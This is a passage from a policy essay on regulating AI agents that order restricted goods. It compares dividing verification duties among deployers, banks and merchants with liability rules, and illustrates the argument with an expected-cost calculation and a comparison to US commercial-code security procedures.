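Splitting the duty works best when each company does a different check and one of them has the final say. For restricted goods, the deployer could confirm which verified customer it is acting for, and the bank could confirm by fingerprint that the customer approved the order. The merchant would judge the licence or business purpose and would have to refuse the sale if anything was missing. It could rely on the bank's check, but would still have to decide for itself whether to sell.

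This division also protects privacy. The bank doesn't need to see the conversation, the merchant doesn't need to know about the customer's other purchases, and the deployer doesn't need a copy of the licence. Reconstructing an order would take investigators longer because they would have to approach several companies, so each company should keep the same order number.

Splitting know-your-customer work among the model provider, the payment rail and the platform isn't worth it for ordinary purchases. It costs more than giving the work to one company, and small firms could struggle to connect to all the others.

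### Liability instead of prescribed checks

A government could also prescribe no checks and instead make companies pay if a product they supplied or ordered causes harm. Each company would then choose its own precautions. This is attractive for technology that changes every few months, because deployers know more about their software than a regulator does, and a prescribed check can become obsolete while companies continue to perform it.

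Liability works badly, though, when the harm is rare and much larger than the company. Suppose one in 2,500 orders for listed goods is malicious, one in 100 of those leads to an attack, and an attack causes $50 million of damage. A check that stops half the malicious orders is then worth, per order:

1/2,500 × 1/100 × 1/2 × $50,000,000 = $100

If the check costs $5, society should want every shop to do it. But a shop with assets of $500,000 can't lose more than that, however bad the attack. To its owner, the same check is worth:

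1/2,500 × 1/100 × 1/2 × $500,000 = $1

A shop that thought only about its own losses would skip the check. Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer with more to lose than the shop might require the check before offering cover, but insurers would have little experience to base a price on. A fine for skipping the check works better because an inspector can impose it after a test purchase, without waiting for an attack.

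Liability gives a large deployer a much stronger reason to be careful than it gives a small one, because a company like Meta could pay the damages from a $50 million attack. It would also encourage precautions no regulator has thought of. But fault would be hard to prove, because a victim would have to show what the deployer knew or should have noticed, and the evidence would be in the deployer's own logs. A law could help by presuming the deployer was at fault if it failed to keep those logs.

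Liability and prescribed checks can also work together. Under the US commercial code, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. Goodwin explains that if the bank follows the procedure in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A similar rule could protect merchants that carry out an approved check before selling restricted goods, and make those that skip it liable for the harm. Merchants would then have little reason to do more than the approved check, so the authority would have to revise it whenever test purchases showed that agents could get past it.
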